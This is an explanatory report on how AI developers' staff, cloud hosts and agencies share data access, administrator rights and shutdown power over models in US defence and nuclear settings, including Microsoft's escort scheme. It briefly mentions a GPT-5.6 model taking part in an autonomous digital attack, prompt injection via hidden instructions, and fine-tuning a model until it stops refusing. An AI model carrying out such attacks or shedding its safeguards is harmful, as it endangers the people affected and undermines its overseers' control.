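# AI company staff inside government agencies: access to data, control of models and power to shut them off

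## The companies, agencies and staff involved

Military and intelligence agencies now buy access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and carry out longer tasks with little supervision. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) signed contracts with four leading model makers in the summer of 2025.

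A model bought in this way is closer to a service than to a piece of equipment. A company usually keeps it running, updates it every few months, and sends people to fix it and train the customer's staff. The supplier therefore keeps some control over the model after the sale, and some of its employees end up working inside the agency.

### Four parties

Four kinds of organisation take part. The AI developer trains the model. The cloud host runs the computers that the model runs on. The integrator, a contractor, builds the model into software that the agency's staff use in their ordinary work. The agency supplies the data and the users, and sets the purposes for which the model is used.

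All four appear in the arrangement that Anthropic described in July 2025. Anthropic had trained special versions of its Claude models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. They ran on infrastructure from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had built Claude into the software that defence and intelligence organisations used on classified networks, which are closed networks that carry secret government information.

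One company can fill two of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models and also runs its own cloud, and TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that Google's offer to the Pentagon included systems already authorised for secret and top secret work. Microsoft and AWS have also signed AI agreements with the Defense Department, but a senior department official described them as "infrastructure companies". A company's name on an agreement is therefore not enough to tell which role it fills.

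### What company staff do

The fullest public account of the work comes from contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cover more than software. The companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and have their engineers and policy experts join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

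The companies promised to forecast the risks that their own future models might bring, reasoning that developers see new capabilities coming before anyone else does. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest because a company has reasons to stress some dangers of its product and pass over others. She would rather rely on independent assessors. The forecasts can still be useful because developers know things that outsiders do not, but this also makes them hard for outsiders to check.

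AI companies also sell user training as a separate service. HigherGov, a site that republishes procurement records, lists an October 2025 agreement under which OpenAI provides "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-warfare headquarters, for $3.5 million.

Some company staff do hands-on technical work. In July 2025 Anthropic planned to find uses for its models together with Defense Department staff, and to build working prototypes fine-tuned on the Department's data. OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it agreed to place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The Intercept quotes a clause under which these engineers can go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", meaning the headquarters that direct operations as well as offices in Washington. The industry calls them forward-deployed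 engineers, a term for a supplier's engineers who work alongside the customer's users, often on the customer's premises. They are also best placed to notice and repair faults.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI also describes a monitoring role for itself. It undertakes to run and update classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or answers and can flag or block them. It also plans to keep safety researchers involved who have government clearance to see classified information.

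Embedded experts can produce software quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported that technology experts built dozens of trial applications alongside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and cargo, during the war with Iran. Integrators and other contractors also embed engineers, so an "embed" in a military headquarters may not work for an AI developer. Contracts record what companies promised to do, which is only a partial guide to what their staff did.

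### Weights, secrecy levels and administrator rights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their weights, because the government could then do far more than send requests to a model. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Some other developers publish theirs, so an agency can keep its own copy of those models.

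Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data to change its skills or behaviour. An agency might fine-tune a model on its own reports so that the model handles military jargon correctly. Khlaaf warned in DefenseScoop that outsiders may be able to extract sensitive training material from a fine-tuned model just by studying its answers.

The US classifies information by the damage its release would do, as confidential, secret or top secret in rising order. The Defense Department also rates cloud systems by impact level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified information, such as personnel or logistics records, and IL6 covers information up to secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes IL7 as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive material, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy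 AI* describes it more loosely as covering highly restricted data. A company needs authorisation at the right level before it can offer its service there, so a model that a million people use for unclassified paperwork may be unavailable to an intelligence analyst.

Some classified systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. People must carry data and software updates in and out by an approved route, so a developer cannot monitor its model directly from its own offices or push out a correction overnight.

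Administrator rights are the technical power to change, inspect or stop a system, which an officer who only types questions into a chatbot does not have. An engineer who can read the logs, replace the model with a new version or shut down the server has extensive administrator rights, regardless of rank or employer.

### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

The leading developers entered the Pentagon through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys and promotes AI across the Department. On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) shows that OpenAI had received its award a month earlier.

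The ceiling is the most the Department may spend. On signing, it obligated only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, 1 per cent of that amount. A July notice from the War Department gives the same ceiling and obligation for Google. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov still listed about $2 million for OpenAI's agreement, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The Cyber Command training deal was thus worth more to OpenAI than the prototype contract, as the journalist Jack Poulson pointed out (Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). Across military AI more widely, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Department had earmarked for nine notable AI firms in a single fiscal year.

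In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The Department planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards, but a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept Claude out, and the Department then excluded Anthropic from its business.

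The Department then turned to other suppliers for classified work. OpenAI signed in February 2026. In May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their products on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which had bought xAI earlier in the year), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The list includes AI developers, cloud hosts and a chip maker. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop that relying on a single partner had proved "irresponsible", and that the Department now wanted several proprietary suppliers and some open-source models. A Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts and others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow, according to the Miami Herald. The Department did not disclose the payments.

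GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three operate at IL5. The Department suggested the ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

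### Other transaction agreements

The 2025 awards were not ordinary government contracts. They were "other transaction agreements", a form that Congress first allowed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to use in 1989 and later opened to the whole Department, for prototypes and production as well as research. An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses. In an other transaction agreement the two sides start, in the phrase of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from a "blank sheet of paper". (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

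These agreements are attractive because they are faster and reach commercial firms that often avoid defence work. Such firms are put off by slow contract awards, fear for their intellectual property, and the special accounting system the government may require. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Secretary made them the default for the Department's software programmes. They can also lead to much larger deals. If a company wins a prototype award by competition and the prototype succeeds, the Department may give it the production work without another competition. GAO found that the Department could not say how often prototypes led to production. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly, officials said, for better insight into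 contractors' costs.

Critics see favouritism as well as flexibility in these negotiated agreements, and one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they suit "sweetheart deals". The lack of records is a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn who controls a military AI system. Agencies seldom publish the full text of ordinary contracts either, but outsiders can infer much of what those contracts contain from the standard clauses, which negotiated agreements lack. The main public spending site, USASpending.gov, omits these agreements, as Poulson explains, and in early 2026 the government began moving the database that does include them behind a login.

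The remaining option is litigation, which has had patchy results. The Intercept received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that one released OpenAI document, with a disputed clause on how seldom the model should refuse requests, was the signed contract, but later withdrew the confirmation. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon now describe the document as a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Secrecy may also hamper the government. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems it has bought.

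### Data, behaviour and the power to stop

Control over a model inside an agency depends on who can see the agency's data, who sets how the model behaves (including what it will refuse to do), and who can change or stop the model.

Within a single deal, different organisations can hold the data, control the model and have the power to shut it off. In the classified arrangement that OpenAI announced in February 2026, the Defense Department supplies the data and may use the model for "all lawful purposes", while cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside its staff. OpenAI sets the model's behaviour, because it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the training, filters and monitoring that limit what the model will do. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but using that legal right might take lawyers and weeks. Because the model runs only in the cloud,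 whoever has administrator rights over the cloud host's machines could switch it off fastest. All of this rests on OpenAI's own account. The amended contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out every line of it before releasing the document.

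## Where the model runs and who operates it

Access to a model depends first on where it runs. To answer a question, a computer loads the model's weights onto its chips, passes the user's text through them and returns the result, usually keeping a log of the exchange. Anyone with administrator rights on that computer can typically copy the weights and redirect the logs, even if the contract forbids it.

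Government customers use models in four main arrangements, ranging from one where the developer operates everything to one where the government has a copy of the weights on its own machines. As customers run more of the system themselves, they take on more work and the developer can see less of how they use the model.

### The developer's own servers

In the simplest arrangement, the agency opens accounts on the developer's service and its staff use the model over the internet, as a business would. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government this way in August 2026. Agencies get them through ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, which is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services.

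The developer keeps the model's weights on servers it owns or rents, and its engineers have administrator rights. The agency's IT staff can add and remove users but cannot inspect or change the model. When the developer replaces the model, an official's next question may go to the new version. Every prompt and attached file goes to the developer's systems, where a contract rather than a physical barrier limits what the company does with it. If the developer closes the account or the agency loses its connection, the service stops at once.

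Agencies with this arrangement get new models soon after release, along with any problems those models have. Kelley noted that GPT-5.6 became available to government only weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP authorisation covers the cloud service, but the models in it change.

### A government region of a commercial cloud

A government region is a set of data centres that a cloud host reserves for public bodies and runs under stricter rules. Microsoft's Azure Government is one. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for unclassified work, uses this kind of infrastructure. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom ChatGPT running in authorised government cloud. According to Breaking Defense (2026), all three models on the portal are modified versions of the public ones, and approval for secret and top secret data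 is much harder to get. Oliverio (2026) noted in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the portal's models for combat. The Department is developing separate systems for that.

Typically the cloud host stores a copy of the weights under an agreement with the developer, and the two companies and the agency share administrator rights. The host's engineers control the machines, the agency controls its own accounts and settings, and the developer prepares each new version, which the host then releases in the region. Because the copy does not depend on the developer's offices, the current version could keep answering if the developer's staff disappeared, as long as the host was legally allowed and willing to run it. Repairs and new versions would stop. An agency loses this protection when the developer and the host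 are the same company, as they can be with Google.

An agency can self-host ChatGPT without holding the model's weights. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* describes a product that agencies can deploy in their own Microsoft Azure cloud, commercial or government, to manage their own security, privacy and compliance more easily. The agency hosts the application that its staff use, but the model runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply.

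OpenAI also promises to keep data on GenAI.mil isolated in the government environment and not to use it to train its "public or commercial models". Fortune (2026) reported the promise more broadly, as a commitment not to train the company's models on the data at all. OpenAI's own wording leaves open whether it could train a government-only model on that data, so the narrower reading is safer.

### A classified, disconnected region

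Some cloud hosts also run regions that connect only to the government's classified networks. People with security clearances operate them on site. After an update arrives by the approved route, the host's staff install it and the agency accepts it for use. Each step takes time, so the model in these regions tends to lag behind the public one.

The developer does not automatically receive logs either. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know. His answer would make sense if the logs never reached Anthropic, but secrecy rules alone could also explain it.

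Administrator rights are hardest to trace in this arrangement. Because OpenAI runs its own safety stack under the February 2026 agreement, some of its staff or software must have some control inside the classified system. But in its announcement the company did not name the cloud host or explain who administers the servers, and the government redacted the contract's oversight section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but that proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' documents for classified networks. How far Anthropic could alter or stop its models in a similar setting was disputed in court.

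Signing an agreement also does not put a model on a classified network. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight suppliers named in May 2026 were already authorised to deploy there.

### Weights on government hardware

In the last arrangement, the agency has its own copy of the weights on its own machines. Its staff, or a contractor that operates the site, have the administrator rights, and the model can keep running without any action by an outside company. Updating the model requires a new delivery of weights. Unless the weights are public, the developer has to agree to give the agency a copy.

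The table shows the usual position in each arrangement. Contracts can shift it, and suppliers seldom publish who has administrator rights.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who has administrator rights | How an update arrives | What leaves the agency's systems | What stops if the developer's connection or staff disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer; the agency manages only its users' accounts | Developer replaces the model centrally | Every prompt and file | The whole service, at once |
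| Government region of a commercial cloud | Cloud host stores a copy for the developer | Host for the machines, agency for its accounts; the developer's share varies | Developer passes a new version to the host, which releases it in the region | Prompts and files go to the region, and should stay there | New versions and repairs; the current model can continue while the host runs it |
| Classified, disconnected region | Cloud host stores a copy inside the region | Host's cleared staff, and cleared developer staff if the contract allows | By an approved transfer route, then installation on site | Nothing automatically | New versions, the developer's monitoring and expert help |
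| Government hardware | Agency, or the contractor that runs its site | Agency or site contractor | A new delivery of weights | Nothing, unless someone carries it out | New versions and expert help |

### The administrative layer

Cloud engineers divide a service into two layers. The data plane handles the customer's content, including prompts, attached files and answers. The control plane is the administrative layer, which covers accounts and permissions, the choice of model version, filter settings, and the monitoring engineers use to see how the system is running.

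Suppose a logistics officer uploads a list of personnel and asks for a summary. An engineer with access only to the data layer could read the list. An engineer with rights only in the administrative layer might not have permission to open it, but could give another account that permission or send copies of future logs elsewhere. The same engineer could replace the model with one that answers differently, or cancel the officer's account. The officer's chat window might look the same after most of these changes.

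Administrative control of a service can matter more than access to its data, because a changed setting affects everyone who uses the service. On a portal with well over a million users, one bad update could spoil a lot of work before anyone traced the cause. Administrators can often get to the data as well, because they can usually grant permissions, including to their own accounts.

Careful operators limit this power by recording every administrative action and requiring a second person to approve the risky ones. If the administrative layer is lost, servers that are already running can often keep answering questions until a security certificate expires or a machine fails and nobody can replace it.

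Suppliers' public promises are mostly about data. OpenAI, for example, has promised that GenAI.mil data stays in the government environment, but it could keep that promise even if engineers outside that environment controlled updates. To find out who controls its model, an agency also has to ask who employs the administrators and whether they can work without a link to the supplier. European governments have gone further with some cloud services by putting a local operator between themselves and a foreign supplier.

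The Defense Department chooses which models are available on GenAI.mil. Individual users had no say in Claude's absence from the portal.

### OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer

The best-documented case of proprietary model weights on government machines is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which looks after part of the US nuclear arsenal. The laboratory belongs to the nuclear weapons complex of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA, so a contractor may operate a model even when it runs on government hardware.

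In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a partnership. The plan was to install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer, and to move the machine to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The o-series are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other NNSA laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) both say that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory explained Microsoft's role.

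In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong quotes his account. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In August 2025 the supercomputer running it moved to the secure network, which allowed the model to be used for weapons work.

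By the end of that month, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, the classified machine. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, and the laboratory ranked it as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

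Los Alamos controls the hardware and the network, and through them it decides who can use the model. The best evidence is its move of Venado onto a secure network. The laboratory had always planned the move, which cut off some ongoing scientific projects, according to the Vox account. Researchers lost access because of the laboratory's decision, with no action by OpenAI. Neither party has explained who administers the model software from day to day, for example who installs patches or reads the usage logs.

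OpenAI has described a narrower role, in which its staff delivered the weights and the company deployed the model. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes wider scientific cooperation, including an event at nine national laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried out AI models and gave feedback. It also states that new projects with the Department will need separate agreements. None of these accounts describes OpenAI engineers running Venado.

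OpenAI's review of use cases is weaker because the company does not run the machine. Its cleared researchers can object to a project, but they depend on the laboratory to tell them about it and to act on the objection. A developer could build in a technical lock, such as a licence key that expires, but neither side has described one at Los Alamos. If OpenAI withdrew, o3 would therefore probably keep running, without updates or advice. That would matter to its users, because Grider, whom Keating interviewed at the laboratory, was surprised by how quickly staff came to depend on it.

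### Cloud-only against local installation

Nine months after the briefcases reached Los Alamos, OpenAI announced that its classified agreement with the Defense Department was cloud-only. OpenAI has therefore not applied that condition to every government customer.

OpenAI gives two reasons for cloud-only deployment. The first is control over safeguards. If OpenAI operates the safety stack in the cloud, it can check for itself whether the Department is crossing OpenAI's "red lines" on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A customer with its own copy of the weights could run the model without OpenAI's classifiers, or fine-tune it until it stopped refusing. Second, OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an edge device, meaning a computer at the point of use, such as the one inside a drone, and that a cloud-only contract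 therefore rules such weapons out. Cloud-only deployment also protects the weights from theft and copying, which is in the company's commercial interest, although OpenAI does not list this among its reasons.

The argument about edge devices is the weaker of the two. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that drones of the kind already flying in Ukraine often use a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer to decide whether an object is a target, and do everything else in the cloud. A large model could help with the rest without leaving the data centre. Even Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post written from inside OpenAI that welcomes the ban on directing lethal autonomous weapons, treats a killer drone run from a cloud model as unrealistic. If so, the cloud-only rule blocks something that was unlikely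 anyway. It does not prevent the likelier use, which is helping people select targets. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran.

The argument about safeguards is stronger, but it depends more on the administrative layer than on the cloud itself. If OpenAI's cleared staff can see the classifiers' alerts and change the settings inside the classified region, the company has a real check on how the Department uses the model. If only the host's or the government's staff can do this, OpenAI may know little more about the model's use than it does at Los Alamos.

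A customer that installs a model locally need not send sensitive data to a cloud host or a developer, and can keep working if the supplier changes its policy or the connection fails. The model also stays the same until the customer replaces it, which helps scientists who need to repeat a result. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, argues for air-gapped systems on security grounds. It warns that cloud models expose data and are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and that hidden biases in the models could affect results.

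Of these dangers, isolation does most to reduce the exposure of data to outsiders. It also makes prompt injection harder to exploit, since a tricked model has no outside connection for sending secrets, but a document carried into the system can still contain hidden instructions. It does nothing about bias, because the model's weights are the same on a private machine as in the cloud. The customer also takes on duties that a cloud host would otherwise perform, including protecting the weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes unreleased weights as a high-value target for foreign states, and warns that where frontier AI development shares a site with nuclear work, a break-in aimed at commercial AI secrets could also yield intelligence close to the nuclear programme.

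The more ordinary drawbacks of running a model on an agency's own computer are the expense and the model's age. Few agencies own a supercomputer like Venado. Los Alamos is getting two more, Mission and Vision, in large part because scientific projects lost access to Venado. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026). New hardware does not come with newer models, however. In August 2026, a year after the laboratory reported o3 running on Venado, agencies on OpenAI's own service could switch to GPT-5.6. OpenAI would have to agree to another delivery to put GPT-5.6 on a disconnected machine at Los Alamos.

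## How company staff are cleared, admitted and supervised

OpenAI's plan for overseeing its models on classified networks depends on engineers and researchers with security clearances, and the government decides who gets one. Before an employee can use a classified system, the government must approve the company and then the employee, someone must agree that the employee needs the information for the job, and an administrator must open an account with suitable rights. The checks are lighter for sensitive but unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil, and most come from the Defense Department's rules for cloud services.

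### The company's clearance

Contractors that handle classified information must follow the industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117. Its section on companies, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), bars a contractor and its employees from seeing classified information until the government has found the company itself eligible. People in the industry call this finding a facility clearance, although it covers a legal entity rather than a building. Storing classified material requires a further approval, so a firm's staff may be able to read it at the Pentagon but not keep it at their own office.

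A company cannot apply for its own clearance. An agency that needs its work must sponsor it, or another contractor that already has a clearance can do so, as early as the bidding stage. An integrator such as Palantir could therefore bring an AI developer into classified work. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, says each clearance must be tied to classified work that the government has awarded or is actively soliciting.

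The government then examines who owns and runs the company. The company must exist under US law, operate from US territory and be free of foreign ownership or influence strong enough to worry the government. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme all need clearances, and the latter two must be US citizens. The government can exempt some other executives from clearance if the company formally excludes them from classified matters. Some of a developer's leaders may therefore be responsible for work they are not allowed to know about.

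To speed up the process, the government may grant an interim clearance at its discretion, or a limited one for a single narrow contract if the agency explains why it has a compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

After clearing a company, the government can revoke the clearance if the company fails to protect information. The company must then return or dispose of its classified material. The government can also invalidate the clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the agency agrees.

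### The employee's clearance

Each employee also needs a personal clearance. The employer nominates them, and the government investigates and decides. A company may nominate staff while its own application is pending, but they get no access to classified information until both clearances are granted.

Cleared staff go through training before they get access, and their employer, including any AI developer, must report on them to the government. *NISPOM in 2026*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, lists adverse information about a cleared employee, suspicious contacts and a change of citizenship among the things the company must report. Dismissing the employee does not cancel the duty.

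To see a classified file, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", which means that someone who already holds the information has judged that the person requires it for an authorised government task. An OpenAI safety researcher with a top secret clearance could still be refused the records of a particular operation without anyone breaking the security rules. This matters for OpenAI's promise to watch how the Department uses its models, because the Department's own officials can decide how much OpenAI's monitors see.

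Only US citizens can have a full clearance. In rare cases, section 117.10 of the industrial security rule allows a foreigner with unusual and urgently needed skills limited access to material classified no higher than secret.

The citizenship requirement for clearances is awkward for AI companies because they recruit from all over the world. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. It estimated that, of the top-tier researchers then working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, because many of these people have since become American citizens. AI companies do not normally publish the citizenship of their research staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people who trained a particular model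 could get a clearance to repair it. An engineer who finds a fault on a classified network may have to describe it to uncleared colleagues without mentioning the data that caused it.

Waiting times are hard to estimate. The section on companies sets no deadline for the government's decision. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants, took around eight months on a typical top secret case in late 2024. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells compliance services to cloud companies, says that suppliers depend on investigations, sponsorship and contract paperwork that they do not control. Companies can avoid much of the wait by hiring people who already have clearances, such as former soldiers, but those recruits may know little about the system they are supposed to look after.

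### The account

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Defense Department's IT agency, writes the government's cloud rules on who may administer the machines on which a model runs. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers systems up to the secret level, and separate policies apply above that. It notes that a cloud host's staff usually have no permission to look at customers' data but may be able to reach it while doing their jobs, so it requires them to be vetted according to the data they could reach.

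The Department grades background investigations in tiers. A Tier 3 investigation supports a secret clearance, and a Tier 5 investigation supports a top secret one. Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust that involve no classified material. The table compares DISA's requirements from January 2025 with those from June 2026, as InfusionPoints summarises them.

| Level | Who may have access | Background check, January 2025 | Background check, June 2026 |
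|---|---|---|---|
| IL4 (sensitive unclassified) | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| IL5 (more sensitive unclassified) | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it | Tier 3 |
| IL6 (up to secret) | US citizens only | Tier 3, or Tier 5 if the person's work could affect the whole government | At least Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified access |

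A foreign researcher with permanent residence can therefore work on GenAI.mil, which operates at IL5, but cannot administer a version of the same model on a secret network.

Log-in rules are also stricter at higher levels. Administrators of IL5 systems need a physical token as well as a password, and IL6 administrators need a token issued for SIPRNet, the military's secret network. In January 2025 the Department had an even stricter standard for all administrators' tokens, but DISA noted that it was not enforcing this standard on the cloud hosts' own staff.

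The January 2025 guide allowed less vetting for engineers who were supervised. At IL5, an engineer whose temporary access let them see customer data needed only a Tier 2 check if the supervising administrator had passed Tier 4. At IL6, the engineer needed Tier 3 and the supervisor Tier 5. This avoids investigating everyone to the highest standard, and it makes sense as long as the supervisor understands the work.

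### Controls on a live session

Cloud operators give administrators limited rights to try to reduce the damage that an administrator, or someone who steals their password, could do. With "just-in-time" access, an engineer has no special rights until a task comes up, and the rights expire when the task is due to be finished. "Just enough access" restricts the engineer to the commands the task requires.

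Suppose that a model on GenAI.mil starts to answer slowly. An engineer opens a support ticket and asks for two hours' permission to read performance figures and restart one service. A colleague approves the request. The system records each command, and the permission expires automatically after two hours. The engineer never needs to open anyone's prompts.

Who approves an engineer's request for access matters a great deal. Some cloud services let the customer approve or refuse before a supplier's engineer opens the customer's content. Microsoft sells this feature as Customer Lockbox. Microsoft also has an internal review called Lockbox, and ProPublica reported that one of the company's own employees in the United States considers the request. The internal review protects the customer against a rogue engineer, but not against something the company itself has decided to do.

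The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied large numbers of its files. Logging, by contrast, seldom stops an action as it happens, but it lets investigators reconstruct what happened if the engineer under suspicion cannot edit the log.

An escort is a second person who stays with someone who is not allowed in alone. The practice comes from building security, where a guard might accompany an uncleared electrician into a secure room. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the federal government, had long recommended it for uncleared or foreign maintenance staff. ProPublica quotes the institute's condition that escorts be both cleared and "technically qualified". Supervising someone's computer commands takes much more knowledge than seeing whether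 an electrician opens a filing cabinet.

Nobody can tell how an AI model will behave by reading its weights. An escort who installs a new version can confirm that nobody altered the file on the way by comparing its digital fingerprint with the approved version's. But finding out what the model does takes testing, usually by people with more expertise than the escort.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

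For almost ten years Microsoft used escorts to let engineers abroad, some of them in China, maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The arrangement, which ProPublica revealed in July 2025, is the best-documented case of a supplier's staff working on military systems they were not allowed to enter. It did not involve AI models, but the rules that followed also apply to the clouds that now host AI.

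The systems held data at IL4 and IL5, the most sensitive levels below classified, including material that directly supports military operations. The Department's rules barred foreigners from any access to this data, but Microsoft had large engineering teams in China, India and Europe and needed a way to use them.

According to ProPublica, a typical job began when a Microsoft cloud product needed technical support. An engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the work, and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met by video on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall, installing a bug fix or going through logs to trace a fault, and then sent the commands. The escort copied and pasted them into the federal cloud, often after little inspection.

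Microsoft could therefore state that its workers abroad had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". These engineers did not enter commands themselves, but they wrote every command that the system carried out and learnt details of how it worked. Former insiders told ProPublica that such details could help a hacker.

The escorts were poorly equipped to object. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied some of them, advertised an escort job in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a valid secret clearance, while specific technical skills were "highly preferred" and "nice to have". Many of the company's escorts were former military personnel. One told ProPublica that people got these jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff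 in China. The escort said the tasks were too varied for anyone to train for them all.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort scheme, said that if an engineer sent a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". He thought such a script could reach only a limited number of systems, and he saw the escort as useful for providing "a recording and a witness". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme, said that escorts were trained for their role before they touched a live system and that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems. Microsoft itself cited Lockbox and automated code reviews as safeguards.

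These defences have some merit. Automated checks can catch known kinds of malicious code faster than any person, and a log helps after the event. The current escort thought a harmful update would "absolutely" come to light, but perhaps not before it had done damage. ProPublica found no evidence that anyone had used the arrangement to attack the government, but noted that this would be hard to know. The escorts could not check the commands, which was a design weakness whether or not anyone exploited it.

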